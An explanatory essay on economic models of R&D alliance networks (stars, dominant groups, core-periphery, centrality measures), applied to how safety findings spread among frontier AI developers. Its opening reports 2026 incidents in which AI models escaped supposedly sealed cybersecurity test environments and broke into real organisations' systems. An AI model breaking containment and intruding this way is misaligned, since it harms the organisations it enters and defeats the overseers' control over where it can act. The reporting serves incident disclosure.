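# R&D alliance networks and the routing of safety knowledge among frontier AI developers

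## Alliance networks and the shapes they take

An R&D alliance is an agreement between two or more firms to do research or development together. It can be a jointly owned company with its own laboratory or an informal pact between two research departments. Partners have other partners, so an industry's alliances form a network. Economists and sociologists have studied these networks for decades, partly because knowledge moves through them. A firm learns from its partners and, indirectly, from its partners' partners. In many industries, a few firms have a large share of the links.

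The companies that train the most capable AI models learn things their rivals could use, including some about safety. If one developer learns that a safeguard fails, how does that knowledge reach the others?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff found three the next day. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published this on July 30 and urged other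 labs to check their own records. A week later Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had behaved in a similar way. Google followed in September. It had been one of the only labs without such a disclosure, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, although its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

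Anthropic learned the news from a public post by OpenAI, which required no alliance. If OpenAI had told only a partner or two, Anthropic might have kept running leaky tests for months, and its chance of hearing would have depended on who talks to whom.

### Firms, links and paths

Economists represent alliances as a graph to study who talks to whom. Each firm is a node, and two firms share a link if they have a current alliance. A venture of three firms normally becomes three links, one for each pair. A firm's degree is the number of partners it has. A path is a chain of links from one firm to another that doesn't visit any firm twice, and its length is the number of links in it.

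*Networks of Collaboration in Oligopoly* (Goyal and Joshi, 2000) gives an example from the drug industry. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Bayer had alliances with both Bristol-Myers and Hoechst, but those two firms had none with each other. The shortest path between them therefore ran through Bayer and had length two.

A component is a set of firms that can all reach one another by paths and have no links to firms outside it. A network with a single component is connected. News that starts in one component and moves only along links cannot reach another.

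The graph simplifies alliances by counting a ten-year joint laboratory and a single joint study as one link each, and by treating every link as running in both directions. It also doesn't record what firms tell each other, since a link shows only that two firms have a formal reason to talk.

### Shapes on seven firms

Seven firms have 21 possible links, each present or absent, which makes more than two million possible networks. Theorists repeatedly study a handful of them. In *Core-Periphery R&D Collaboration Networks*, Persitz draws several of these using firms numbered 1 to 7, and the same seven firms can illustrate the others.

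In the empty network, no firm has a partner, and in the complete network, every firm is a partner of every other firm. In the star, firm 1 is linked to each of the other six, which have no links among themselves. In the dominant group, firms 1, 2 and 3 are all partners of one another, and firms 4 to 7 have no partners.

A core-periphery network divides the firms into two sets. Every core firm has a link to every other core firm, and no peripheral firm has a link to another peripheral firm. That rule leaves open how the periphery attaches to the core, and most of the differences that matter lie there. With firms 1, 2 and 3 as the core:

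- If the periphery does not attach at all, the result is the dominant group again.
- If each peripheral firm attaches to exactly one core firm, the result is a hub-and-spoke network. Firms 4 and 5 might attach to firm 1, firm 6 to firm 2, and firm 7 to firm 3. Persitz singles out the version in which all four attach to the same core firm, which he calls the gate.
- If each peripheral firm attaches to all three core firms, the result is a set of interlinked stars: firms 1, 2 and 3 are each the centre of a star, and the stars share their outer members. (Goyal and Joshi use the name more widely, for layered networks with more than two tiers.)

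Persitz acknowledges that the literature has no settled definition of core and periphery. Many authors require just a dense core and a sparse periphery, and real alliance networks usually qualify only in this looser sense.

Ecologists used the idea of nestedness long before economists did. *Nestedness in complex networks* (Mariani, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the tendency of nodes to interact with subsets of the partners of better-connected nodes. Suppose firm 1 has links to everyone, firm 2 has links to firms 1, 3, 4 and 5, and firm 3 has links to firms 1, 2 and 4. Then firms 6 and 7 have only firm 1 as a partner, firm 5 has firms 1 and 2, and firm 4 has firms 1, 2 and 3, so each longer list contains the shorter ones. A star is also nested, but the hub-and-spoke network with three hubs is not, because firm 6 is a partner of firm 2 but not of firm 1, which has more partners.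 In a perfectly nested network, a small firm has trouble bypassing the best-connected firm, because all its other partners also deal with that firm.

### Two ways to measure a hub

"Hub" can mean a firm with far more partners than most, or one that lies on most of the shortest paths between other firms. The same firm often meets both definitions, but not always. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) treats both properties as measures of centrality.

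His betweenness covers the second meaning. A firm's betweenness is the share of the shortest paths between two other firms that pass through it, averaged over all pairs of other firms. There are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such pairs in a network of n firms, or 15 for seven. In the star, all 15 pairs depend on firm 1, so its betweenness is 1 and everyone else's is 0. In the interlinked stars, firms 4 and 5 can reach each other through firm 1, firm 2 or firm 3, so each of these gets a third of the credit. There are six pairs like this, so each core firm has a betweenness of 2/15, or about 0.13.

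Freeman interprets betweenness as a potential for control. He took the idea from the earliest work on the subject, by Alex Bavelas and others around 1950, which held that a person on the path between two others can withhold or distort a message. A hub with a high score may still pass on everything it receives.

Degree centralisation deals with the first meaning, and it describes a whole network instead of one firm:

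**C = Σ (largest degree − degree of firm i) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))**

The denominator is the largest value the sum can take, which occurs in a star. The firm at the centre of a star has n − 1 partners and each of the other n − 1 firms has one, so the sum is made up of n − 1 differences of n − 2 each. With seven firms, it is 6 × 5 = 30. For a star, the numerator therefore equals the denominator and the score is 1.

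Freeman checks that small changes to a star only lower the sum. Adding a link between two outer firms gives each of them two partners and lowers the sum to 28. Removing a link leaves the centre with five partners. The firm that was cut off then has five fewer partners than the centre, and the other five firms each have four fewer, so the sum is 25.

In a complete network every firm has the same degree, so all the differences are zero and so is the score. The score is also 0 for an empty network and for a ring, in which each firm has two neighbours. A low score therefore indicates that firms have similar numbers of partners, whether or not they are well connected.

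Applied to the seven firms, the two formulas give these values:

| Network | Links | Degree centralisation | Betweenness of firm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Dominant group | 3 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Hub-and-spoke, three hubs | 7 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Hub-and-spoke, one gate | 7 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Interlinked stars | 15 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Nested example | 10 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

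The three-hub network and the interlinked stars have similar centralisation scores based on partner counts (0.47 and 0.40), but they differ in how much firms 4 and 5 depend on firm 1. If firm 1 shares nothing in the three-hub network, firms 4 and 5 hear nothing from anyone, whereas in the interlinked stars they have two other sources. In the dominant group, three members hold all the links, but none of them ever relays a message to another firm, because the outsiders cannot be reached.

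Freeman's third measure, closeness, is higher when a firm's average distance to the others is shorter. It suits cases where hearing early is most important. He had little evidence that centrality matters for companies. A 1974 study by John Czepiel found that steel firms more central in an informal network generally adopted a new casting process sooner, but the result was not statistically significant.

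### Competitor hubs and third-party hubs

Neither formula takes account of who the hub is. For safety knowledge that may matter more than the score.

In Goyal and Joshi's model, the firm at the centre of the star sells in the same market as the firms around it. Each alliance lowers both partners' production costs, so the firm with the most alliances has the lowest costs and an advantage over its partners. This central firm is a competitor hub, and it has to consider what its rivals will do with any information it passes on.

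A third-party hub is a body that does not compete with the developers, such as an industry forum, an outside evaluator, or a government institute. In the incidents of 2026, the hub was Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. It ran the test environments in Anthropic's case, in Meta's, and in a separate OpenAI incident reported on August 4, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Kerns names the same company in Google's case. If only the testing contracts are counted as links, the network is a star, with Irregular at the center and each of the four developers connected only to it.

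Even so, the warning that prompted Anthropic's search in July did not come through Irregular. According to Anthropic, neither company knew that the test machines had live internet access until that search, and Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. A hub can pass on only the problems it has noticed, and it can also be the source of them. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta incident to the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Irregular sells no rival model, but it still has interests of its own because the developers are its customers.

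Any claim that a network has or lacks a hub also depends on whether the analyst counted third parties as nodes. Suppose six developers agree to share what they know through one forum. If the forum is counted as a seventh node, it is the centre of a star, and centralisation is 1. If it is left out and the agreement is drawn as links among the six members, the network is complete, and centralisation is 0.

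### The developers and what they know

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody keeps an official register of these companies, but the signatories of a White House commitment on safety controls and independent audits come close to one for the United States. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026, as reported by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The list is imperfect because Nvidia is better known for its chips than for its models, and no Chinese company signed. These six companies can have at most 15 links between them, whereas a typical alliance dataset covers hundreds or thousands of firms. In a network this small, one new agreement can change the overall shape.

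What these companies learn about making models safe comes in four kinds.

Research methods are ways to find out whether a model is dangerous, or to make it less so. One example is the Virology Capability Test, an evaluation of models' knowledge of viruses. It received money from the AI Safety Fund, a partner of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

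Test results are a developer's findings from applying such methods to its own models. For example, Anthropic's published report on its Mythos 5 model includes benchmarks of how well the model finds new software vulnerabilities.

Threats and vulnerabilities concern attackers and the weaknesses they can exploit. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards, as its first example. It also covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models.

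Incidents are events that have already happened, such as the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its records.

One disclosure can belong to more than one kind. OpenAI's July 21 post, for example, reported an incident that involved a previously unknown vulnerability. But the kinds do not all travel in the same direction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* treats incident reporting as typically one-way, from a company to an authority, within a set period after the event. A developer could fully meet that duty without any rival learning of the incident, unless the authority passed the news on and so became a third-party hub.

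## How market rivalry decides which firms link up

When two competitors form an R&D alliance, each helps the other. Economists have built a family of models of this exchange. Firms first choose their partners, and each alliance lowers what it costs both partners to make one more unit of their product. All the firms, including partners, then compete with one another to sell their products. In some of these models, a hub forms among firms that started out identical.

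A modeller needs a rule for when a network stops changing in order to predict its final shape. The usual rule is pairwise stability, which Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky introduced in 1996. A network is pairwise stable if no firm gains by cutting a link and no two unlinked firms would both agree to add one. The rule treats cutting and adding differently because a firm can leave an alliance on its own but needs its partner's consent to enter one.

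### Rivals with too many partners

Goyal and Moraga-González (2001), in *R&D Networks*, model firms that choose both how much research to do and whom to share it with. If the firms sell in separate markets, the complete network is the only stable one, and it is also best for profits and society. Under strong rivalry, the complete network is still stable, but the firms as a group would do better with fewer links, or with some firms having more partners than others.

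The reason lies in research effort. In an earlier version of their paper, Goyal and Moraga-González (2000) report that each firm's effort falls as collaboration increases if the firms are Cournot competitors, meaning each decides how much to produce and the market then sets the price. *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, 2025) gives the formula behind this. With five firms selling the same product, research that cuts a firm's own unit cost by 1 raises its output by 5/6. But each partner gets the same cost cut and expands too, which lowers the firm's output by 1/6 per partner. With four partners, the firm's output therefore rises by only 1/6.

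The figures below apply that formula to invented numbers and come from neither paper. In this example, five identical firms can form links at no cost. The highest price any buyer would pay is 20 above the starting unit cost, and research costs three times the square of the effort.

| Partners per firm | Own effort | Total cut in unit cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty network) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 9.39 |
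| 2 (ring) | 0.61 | 1.82 | 12.12 |
| 4 (complete network) | 0.19 | 0.97 | 12.10 |

Firms in the complete network reach exactly the same unit cost as they would alone, but spend far less on research. The ring is very slightly better for firms and clearly better for buyers, because output is about 4% higher.

But the ring doesn't last, because two firms that are not yet partners can each raise their profit from 12.12 to 14.63 by linking up. The other three firms' profits then fall to 10.08 or 11.20. The complete network is stable, since cutting one link would reduce a firm's profit from 12.10 to 10.57. Goyal and Moraga-González describe this as "excessive incentives" to collaborate, where a new link is profitable partly because it hurts firms that have no say in it.

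Whether extra links reduce a firm's research effort depends on how the model treats research and how closely the firms' products substitute for each other. *Hybrid R&D* (Goyal, Konovalov and Moraga-González, 2003) separates a firm's in-house research from its joint projects, and in its model an extra joint project raises in-house research. In *The Effects of Connectivity, Proximity and Market Structure on R&D Networks*, effort rises with the number of links in weakly competitive markets and falls where products are closer substitutes.

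### From links to profits

Goyal and Joshi leave research effort out and put a price on links instead. Each alliance costs both partners a fixed sum f and lowers both unit costs by a fixed amount γ, whoever the partner is. With n firms in Cournot competition, firm i produces

**q_i = [a + nγk_i − γ(sum of the other firms' links)] / (n + 1)**

where k_i is its number of links and a is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the starting unit cost. Its profit before link costs is q_i squared.

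A new alliance adds one link to the firm and one to its partner. The firm's own link adds nγ to the numerator and its partner's subtracts γ, so the firm's output always rises by γ(n − 1)/(n + 1), however many partners either firm has. A link between two other firms lowers its output by 2γ/(n + 1). Because an alliance raises both partners' output, every pair of firms wants one if links cost almost nothing, and the complete network is the only stable outcome.

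The result reverses, and no alliance survives, if the firms sell identical products and compete on price. A firm then makes money only if its costs are lower than everyone else's. Such a firm must have partners, but they earn nothing, so they would drop the link to save even a tiny link cost. Goyal and Joshi sensibly treat this case as a benchmark, because making the products slightly different brings the complete network back.

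They also consider a race in which every firm tied for the lowest cost has a chance at a patent and all others get nothing. With at least four firms, the stable networks are dominant groups of three or more, up to the whole industry. A pair is too small, because two outsiders could match its costs by linking with each other. Against a group of three, an outsider has no reason to form a single link, because its costs would still be too high to win anything.

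### When alliances are expensive

Real alliances take staff and money. When the cost of a link, f, is substantial, a firm has to weigh it against the value of the next link. In the Cournot version, that value rises with the number of links the firm already has. Each link adds the same amount to output, but profit is output squared, so the addition raises profit more for a firm that already sells a lot.

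Suppose two unlinked firms each have at least one partner, and each finds its existing links worth the cost. A further link would be worth even more to both, so they would agree to form it. In a stable network, all firms with any partners must therefore be partners of one another. Apart from the empty and complete networks, only dominant groups can be stable.

Goyal and Joshi add a condition to pairwise stability: no firm may gain by cutting all its links at once. A numerical example shows why they need it. The numbers are not theirs, though the formulas are. Take five firms with a = 20 and γ = 1, so that

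**q_i = [20 + 5k_i − (sum of the others' links)] / 6**

and let each side pay 4.6 per link. In the complete network, every firm earns 16 and pays 18.4 for its four links. Cutting one link would save 4.6 and lose 4.89, so no firm cuts just one. Cutting all four would save 18.4 and lose only 14.22. Without the extra condition, a network in which everyone loses money would count as stable.

The same formulas give the stable networks at other link costs:

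| Cost of a link to each side | Stable networks |
|---|---|
| Below 2.22 | Complete |
| 2.22 to 3.56 | Complete, or a dominant group of four |
| 3.56 to 4.44 | Dominant group of three or four |
| 4.44 to 4.89 | Dominant group of two or three |
| Above 4.89 | Empty |

In larger industries the decline is less smooth. With eleven firms, Goyal and Joshi's formula implies that as costs rise, smaller and larger groups both break up before a group of four does. Members of a small group have too little advantage over outsiders to justify the expense, and members of a large group mostly face rivals as strong as themselves.

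At many link costs, more than one size of dominant group is stable, and the model doesn't determine which one forms. In *The Evolution of R&D Networks*, Dawid and Hellmann (2012) let firms revise one link at a time and occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the industry spends almost all its time with a dominant group, usually of one particular size, and that size shrinks as links get more expensive. They leave out Goyal and Joshi's extra condition because long contracts may stop a firm from dropping all its partners at once.

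### A hub that pays its partners

When each link costs 4.6, the five firms end up with a linked group of two or three. None of the networks so far has a hub, but one can form when partners pay each other.

Suppose firm 1 collects partners one at a time. The table gives the value of each new link, before its cost, to firm 1 and to the firm that joins:

| Link | Worth to firm 1 | Worth to the new partner |
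|---|---|---|
| First | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Second | 5.78 | 4.44 |
| Third | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Fourth | 7.56 | 3.56 |

Firm 1 gains more from each new link than from the last because it is already larger. Each new partner gains less than the one before because it has already lost sales to a stronger firm 1. From the second link on, the new partner wouldn't pay 4.6 to join, but firm 1 can afford to cover the difference.

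In the finished star, the hub produces 6 units and earns 36 before link costs, while each spoke produces 3 units and earns 9. A spoke that left would earn 5.44, so its link is worth 3.56 to it, which is 1.04 less than the 4.6 it spends on the link. The hub therefore has to pay each spoke at least about 1.04 to keep it. The hub can afford this because each link is worth 2.96 more to it than its own share of the cost. Two spokes that linked with each other would gain 4.44 each, which is also less than 4.6, so they don't link.

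After covering its own link costs and paying the spokes just enough to keep them in the network, the hub is left with 13.42 and each spoke with 5.44. If no firms had formed alliances, each of the five would have earned 11.11, about twice what a spoke gets in the network. The spokes still accept the payments because each decides alone, and a spoke that left would still face a hub with three other partners.

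Payments between firms also make the small dominant groups unstable. In a group of three, a member would gain 6.22 from linking with an outsider, and the outsider would gain 3.56. Their combined gain of 9.78 exceeds the 9.20 the link would cost them, so the member can pay the outsider to agree.

In this example the star holds only for link costs between 4.44 and 4.89. Below that range the spokes link with one another, and above it the hub can't afford the payments. Goyal and Joshi conclude that the range widens without limit as the number of firms grows. But with a = 20 and γ = 1, their formula gives the spokes a negative output once there are more than 23 firms, so the market would have to grow too for their conclusion to hold.

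With payments, the only other unequal networks that can be stable and leave no firm cut off are interlinked stars, in Goyal and Joshi's wider sense of the term. Without payments, neither shape is stable. Similarly, *The Effect of Entry on R&D Networks* (Petrakis and Tsakas, 2016) reports that in Goyal and Moraga-González's three-firm model, which has no payments, the complete network is always stable and the star never is.

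Goyal and Joshi interpret the payment as a subsidy towards the partner's cost of forming the link, so a large firm that covers most of a joint project's budget would count as paying. Their evidence is limited. They cite published maps of pharmaceutical and biotechnology alliances that contain stars and interlinked stars, which support the predicted network shape but not the payments.

### When concentration is efficient

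Westbrock (2008), in *Natural concentration in industrial research collaboration*, argues that society often gains from the star, so it need not be a market failure. A technique that saves a dollar per unit is worth more to a firm making a million units than to one making a thousand. Westbrock starts with a planner who controls all production of a single product and can create one link fewer than there are firms. The planner's best choice is a star in which the central firm makes everything.

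Firms that set their own output are a harder case, because the firm at the centre of a star gains market power. For any given number of links, the sum of profits and consumer benefit is still largest when the links are distributed as unequally as possible. The efficient network is empty, complete, a dominant group, or one with a core whose members are linked to every firm that has a partner.

In the five-firm example, arranging the four links as a chain instead of a star leaves total output at 18 and the price unchanged, but lowers the firms' combined profit before link costs from 72 to 66. At 4.6 per link, the star gives buyers and firms together the largest total benefit of any possible network, 197.2, compared with 194.4 without alliances. Buyers gain more than this increase, while the firms' combined profit after link costs falls from 55.6 without alliances to 35.2 in the star.

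Firms won't necessarily form the efficient network. In Westbrock's model, they form too few links when their products are close substitutes and too many when the products differ strongly. When the products differ moderately, firms form about the right number of links but spread them too evenly among themselves. In Dawid and Hellmann's model, the predicted networks are always inefficient, and numerical results suggest that firms have too few partners when links are fairly cheap.

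This is hard to reconcile with Goyal and Moraga-González's finding of too many alliances, and the difference seems to come from the models' assumptions. In their model, links are free and extra ones reduce research effort. In the other two, a link brings a fixed benefit and the firms bear its whole cost, while buyers get part of the gain. To judge whether a real industry has too many alliances, an economist would first need to know which set of assumptions fits it better.

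### Evidence for the two forces

All these results are theorems or calculations, and they assume that firms benefit from others' research and lose sales to rivals whose research succeeds. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* measures both effects for American firms between 1980 and 2001 by distinguishing firms that work on similar technology from firms that sell in similar markets. It finds that a firm gains from research by firms with similar technology through spillovers, which are benefits from knowledge it did not pay for, and loses business when firms in similar markets do research. The spillovers are larger. But the study measures spillovers among firms in general, allied or not, so it can't confirm that an alliance lowers anyone's costs.

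In *Network Formation with Local Complements and Global Substitutes*, König, Hsieh and Liu model how the two forces shape the network itself. A firm benefits when its partners are more active and loses when the industry as a whole is more active, and it chooses its partners and its own activity level together. They report that the model is consistent with observed networks and can be estimated even for large ones. A related 2019 model by König, Xiaodong Liu and Yves Zenou takes the network as given, so it is more relevant to the effects of alliances than to who forms them.

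### Where the assumptions give way

Goyal and Joshi make all firms identical to show that inequality can arise even when firms start out the same. Heydari and colleagues drop that assumption in the Goyal and Moraga-González model and let some firms get more out of their research than others. A weak partner contributes little to a link but gains a lot from it, so if the gap between the firms is large enough, the strong firm does better without the link. The complete network then breaks up into two components, with strong firms linked among themselves in one and weak firms in the other.

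When the productivity gap is moderate, simulations by Heydari and colleagues produce networks closer to a hub. With three strong and three weak firms, some stable networks have one or two strong firms linked to every other firm, but none has a weak firm in that position. When only one strong firm links to both groups, every path between the other strong firms and the weak ones runs through it, and its betweenness is 0.6. This hub needs a productivity gap of the right size but no payments. The researchers show this only for two types of firm and very small industries, where a computer can check the possible networks, and it may not hold for larger ones.

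Firms are also short-sighted under pairwise stability, because they judge each link as if nothing else would change afterwards. Petrakis and Tsakas study two established firms and a possible newcomer, all of which think ahead. The established firms sometimes form an alliance they would otherwise refuse, because it keeps the newcomer out. In other cases, the more efficient established firm turns down a profitable alliance with the other and waits to ally with the newcomer, which is a better partner. When firms think ahead, alliances between two firms that exclude the third are more common than under pairwise stability.

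Another assumption is that every firm knows what a link is worth. In the five-firm star, a spoke that overestimated the value of a link with another spoke by 4% would want to form it. If two spokes made that mistake about each other, they would link and the network would no longer be a star. Real partners know much less about a link's value. Kesavayuth, Manasakis and Zikos (2012), in *Upstream R&D networks*, note that alliances may end early or disappoint, and that complete contracts for something as intangible as research are very hard to write.

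The same paper shows that alliances depend partly on whether firms compete on price or quantity, so this literature can't safely be summarized as "more rivalry, fewer alliances." Its model has three suppliers, each selling parts to a different manufacturer. When the suppliers set prices, all three link up, whereas price competition produced no links in Goyal and Joshi's benchmark. When they set quantities and partners absorb much of each other's research, two link up and shut out the third.

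Modeling alliances as two-party links distorts ordinary alliances less than it distorts industry forums, where a firm that joins is linked to all the members at once. Westbrock found that only 14% of the new alliances recorded between 1990 and 2002 in a large commercial database had more than two members. Goyal and Joshi compare their results with a model by Francis Bloch in which firms join whole coalitions and every member benefits from every other. With similar demand and costs, and links that are nearly free, Goyal and Joshi's firms all link to one another, while Bloch's split into two blocs, the larger with roughly three quarters of the industry. In an industry of seven firms, six would form one bloc and the seventh would be alone.

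In most of these models, an alliance benefits firms only by lowering their production costs. Kesavayuth and colleagues cite work by Frédéric Deroian and Frédéric Gannon in which firms improve their products instead, and the results are similar as long as the products are much alike. Neither approach covers knowledge that doesn't lower a rival's costs or improve its products, and some safety research may be of that kind.

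In Goyal and Joshi's model, nothing travels more than one step, which is the model's most important gap for studying how knowledge is routed. A spoke's unit cost depends on how many partners it has, and it gets no benefit from what the hub has learned from the other spokes. The hub therefore relays nothing, even though it has most of the links. Goyal and Joshi suggest that future work add spillovers that weaken with distance along the network. With such spillovers, or in models where firms link up to gain access to information, a firm would also care who its partner's partners are.

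## How the search for information creates a core and a periphery

A firm looking for news cares about how quickly it can hear from every other firm, as well as how many partners it has. Economists have modeled this motive too. In their models, news travels beyond the first partner, so a link between two firms usually helps a third, which may now hear things sooner. In the models of price and quantity competition, by contrast, such a link reduces the third firm's sales. Hubs also form in the news models, but the hub is often worse off than its partners.

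### The connections model

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, set out the simplest version. They had friendships and job openings in mind as much as business. Every member of the network has news worth 1 to every other member, and the news keeps only a fraction δ of its value at each step it travels. Only the shortest path counts. A link costs each side c, so member i ends up with

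**u_i = Σ δ^(distance from i to j) − c × (number of i's links)**

where the sum runs over everyone i can reach.

Suppose δ is 0.5. A direct partner is worth 0.5 and a partner's partner 0.25, so replacing a two-step route with a direct link gains 0.25. If links cost less than that, every firm links to every other. If they cost more, the star becomes the best network for the group, because it connects seven firms with six links instead of 21 and keeps every pair within two steps.

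The firm at the centre gains little from this arrangement. At a link cost of 0.4, it receives information worth 3 from its six direct links and pays 2.4 for them, leaving 0.6. Each outer firm receives 0.5 from the centre and 1.25 from the other five firms, pays 0.4, and keeps 1.35. In Goyal and Joshi's star, the central firm earned far more than its partners because it had the lowest costs in the market, whereas here it pays for links that mostly carry information between other firms.

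Once a link costs more than 0.5, the centre drops its partners, since each is worth only 0.5 to it, even though the seven firms together would still gain from a star at any cost up to 1.125. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that when c is above δ, every member of a stable network has either no links or at least two, because nobody will keep a partner who brings no information from anyone else. In a version of their model where information travels at most two links, no member of a stable network can cut two others off from each other by dropping its own links at these same high costs.

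The model treats all members as identical, so it can't predict which of them ends up in the centre. It doesn't guarantee a star either. With four members and δ at 0.5, a ring is also stable at costs from 0.25 to 0.375, and a line is stable from 0.375 to 0.5.

### Strong firms and weak firms

Persitz adds a difference between firms. Strong firms come up with ideas more often than weak ones, and they are also better at turning other firms' ideas into products. Everything else stays as in the connections model, including what a link costs and how fast news moves. Firm i's value is

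**V_i = Σ δ^(distance from i to j) × w_ij − c × (number of i's links)**

where w_ij depends on whether i and j are strong or weak.

This example applies his formulas to invented numbers. Firms 1, 2 and 3 are strong, and firms 4 to 7 are weak. δ is again 0.5. News is worth 10 between two strong firms, 4 between a strong and a weak one, and 2 between two weak ones.

| Cost of a link to each side | Network | Links | Total value before link costs |
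|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Complete | 21 | 90 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Every weak firm linked to all three strong firms | 15 | 84 |
| 1 to 2 | Hub-and-spoke: every weak firm linked to one strong firm | 7 | 65.5 to 68 |
| 2 to 2.5 | Strong firms linked to one another, weak firms alone | 3 | 30 |

Each threshold is the cost at which one kind of link stops being worth having:

- **0.5:** Two weak firms that share a strong partner already hear from each other in two steps, which is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to each. A direct link would be worth 1, so it adds only 0.5.
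- **1:** A strong firm can hear from a weak one through another strong firm, which is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. A direct link is worth 2, so it adds 1.
- **2:** If a strong firm has no other route to a weak one, the link is worth the full 0.5 × 4 = 2. Above this cost, a strong firm won't keep a weak partner that brings nobody else with it.
- **2.5:** Two strong firms that share a partner get 2.5 from each other without a link and 5 with one. Above this cost they make do with the shared partner.

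Below 1, the network that forms is the only stable one and also the best. Above 0.5, strong firms already have an advantage in timing as well as talent, because a weak firm's idea reaches every strong firm before it reaches any other weak firm. Persitz concludes that the network widens the gap between strong and weak firms.

In the range between 1 and 2, the best network has all four weak firms attached to the same strong firm, so they are two steps apart. But any arrangement with one strong partner per weak firm is also stable. If firms 4 and 5 attach to firm 1, firm 6 to firm 2 and firm 7 to firm 3, most pairs of weak firms are three steps apart, and total value is 2.5 lower with the same number of links.

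Persitz describes this as a failure to coordinate, but in this example strong firms also have a reason to avoid being the gate. At a link cost of 1.5, the gate nets 9 and the other two strong firms net 11 each. The gate gets 2 from its link to each weak firm, which leaves 0.5 after the link cost. The other strong firms hear from the weak firms through the gate, which is worth 1 per weak firm and requires no extra link. Every strong firm would therefore prefer that another one be the gate.

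A weak firm can also end up in the middle. At costs between 1 and 1.375, another stable network has firms 5, 6 and 7 each linked to a different strong firm, and all three linked to firm 4. Firm 4 has no strong partners but has as many partners as any strong firm. The strong firms refuse to link with it because its information already reaches them in two steps. This network uses nine links when seven would do, and at a cost of 1.2 it is worth 3.8 less than the network with a single gate.

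### Why strong firms turn weak ones away

The largest loss comes between 2 and 2.5. Take a cost of 2.25. In the only stable network, each strong firm keeps 5.5 and each weak firm gets nothing, for a total of 16.5. If firm 1 took on all four weak firms, the total would rise to 36.5:

| | Weak firms left out | Firm 1 as the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Firms 2 and 3, each | 5.5 | 9.5 |
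| Weak firms, each | 0 | 3.25 |

Every firm gains except firm 1, which would lose 0.25 on each link with a weak firm and therefore refuses. It would accept if each weak firm paid it slightly more than 0.25. In Goyal and Joshi's star, the hub paid the spokes instead, because the hub gained most from each link.

Persitz gives a general formula for what the group gains by connecting the weak firms. In this example the gain is 8 × (4.75 − c), so including them is worthwhile as long as the cost c is below 4.75, which is more than twice the cost at which firm 1 starts refusing. The gap between these two costs grows with the number of firms, because each extra firm is another that the weak firms could get information from or give it to.

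He leaves out market rivalry but suggests that c can partly stand in for it, with a high value when partners sell the same product and a low one when their products differ. If so, an industry of close rivals would be more likely to leave its weaker firms out of the network. The thresholds also assume that news moves only along links, which would not hold if firms published it.

### When every route counts

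In Persitz's model, a firm wants to be among the first to hear of an idea, so a second route to the same source is worthless. *The efficiency and stability of R&D networks* (König, Battiston and colleagues, 2012) instead assumes that firms build up knowledge by recombining what they learn. An idea that arrives by two routes may then be useful twice, since different firms have worked on it along the way. A firm's knowledge grows in proportion to its own stock plus the stocks of its partners. Because its partners' stocks grow in the same way, the knowledge of all firms connected to one another, directly or through other firms, eventually grows at the same rate.

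That rate depends on the network's largest eigenvalue, λ, which measures how fast the number of possible routes multiplies with each added step, counting routes that double back. In a complete network of 24 firms, every step offers 23 choices, so λ is 23. In a star of 24 firms, a step from the centre offers 23 choices but a step from an outer firm offers one, so the number of routes grows by a factor of 23 every two steps and λ is the square root of 23, or about 4.8. A firm's payoff is λ minus c times its number of links.

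The effect on stability is easiest to see with numbers. The table uses 24 identical firms and a link cost of 0.1, with figures calculated from König and colleagues' formulas:

| Network | λ | Payoff per firm | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23 | 20.7 | No |
| Two separate groups of 12, complete inside | 11 | 9.9 | Yes |
| Star | 4.8 | 2.5 for the centre, 4.7 for the others | Yes |

The complete network is by far the best, but it is unstable because any single link adds only 0.08 to λ and costs 0.1. A firm that cuts a link slows growth for all 24 firms but bears only its own share of the loss. The star network is stable even though every firm in it does badly. Two outer firms would each gain only 0.05 from linking, which is also less than the link costs.

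In a large industry, linking every pair of firms stops being efficient once a link costs more than about 0.5. The efficient network is then nested, with at least one firm linked to all the others as long as the cost stays below 1. König and colleagues find that for ten firms, the best network in this range is always Persitz's network with a single gate. In large industries, that network is very close to the best.

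The efficient network is also unstable, for much the same reason as in Persitz's model. If a fully linked group of ten takes in one outsider, the outsider's λ rises from 0 to about 9, but each existing member's λ rises by only about 0.01. The member linked to the outsider would therefore keep the link only if it cost less than this small gain. König and colleagues prove more generally that, unless link costs are extreme, the efficient network is never stable once the industry is large enough.

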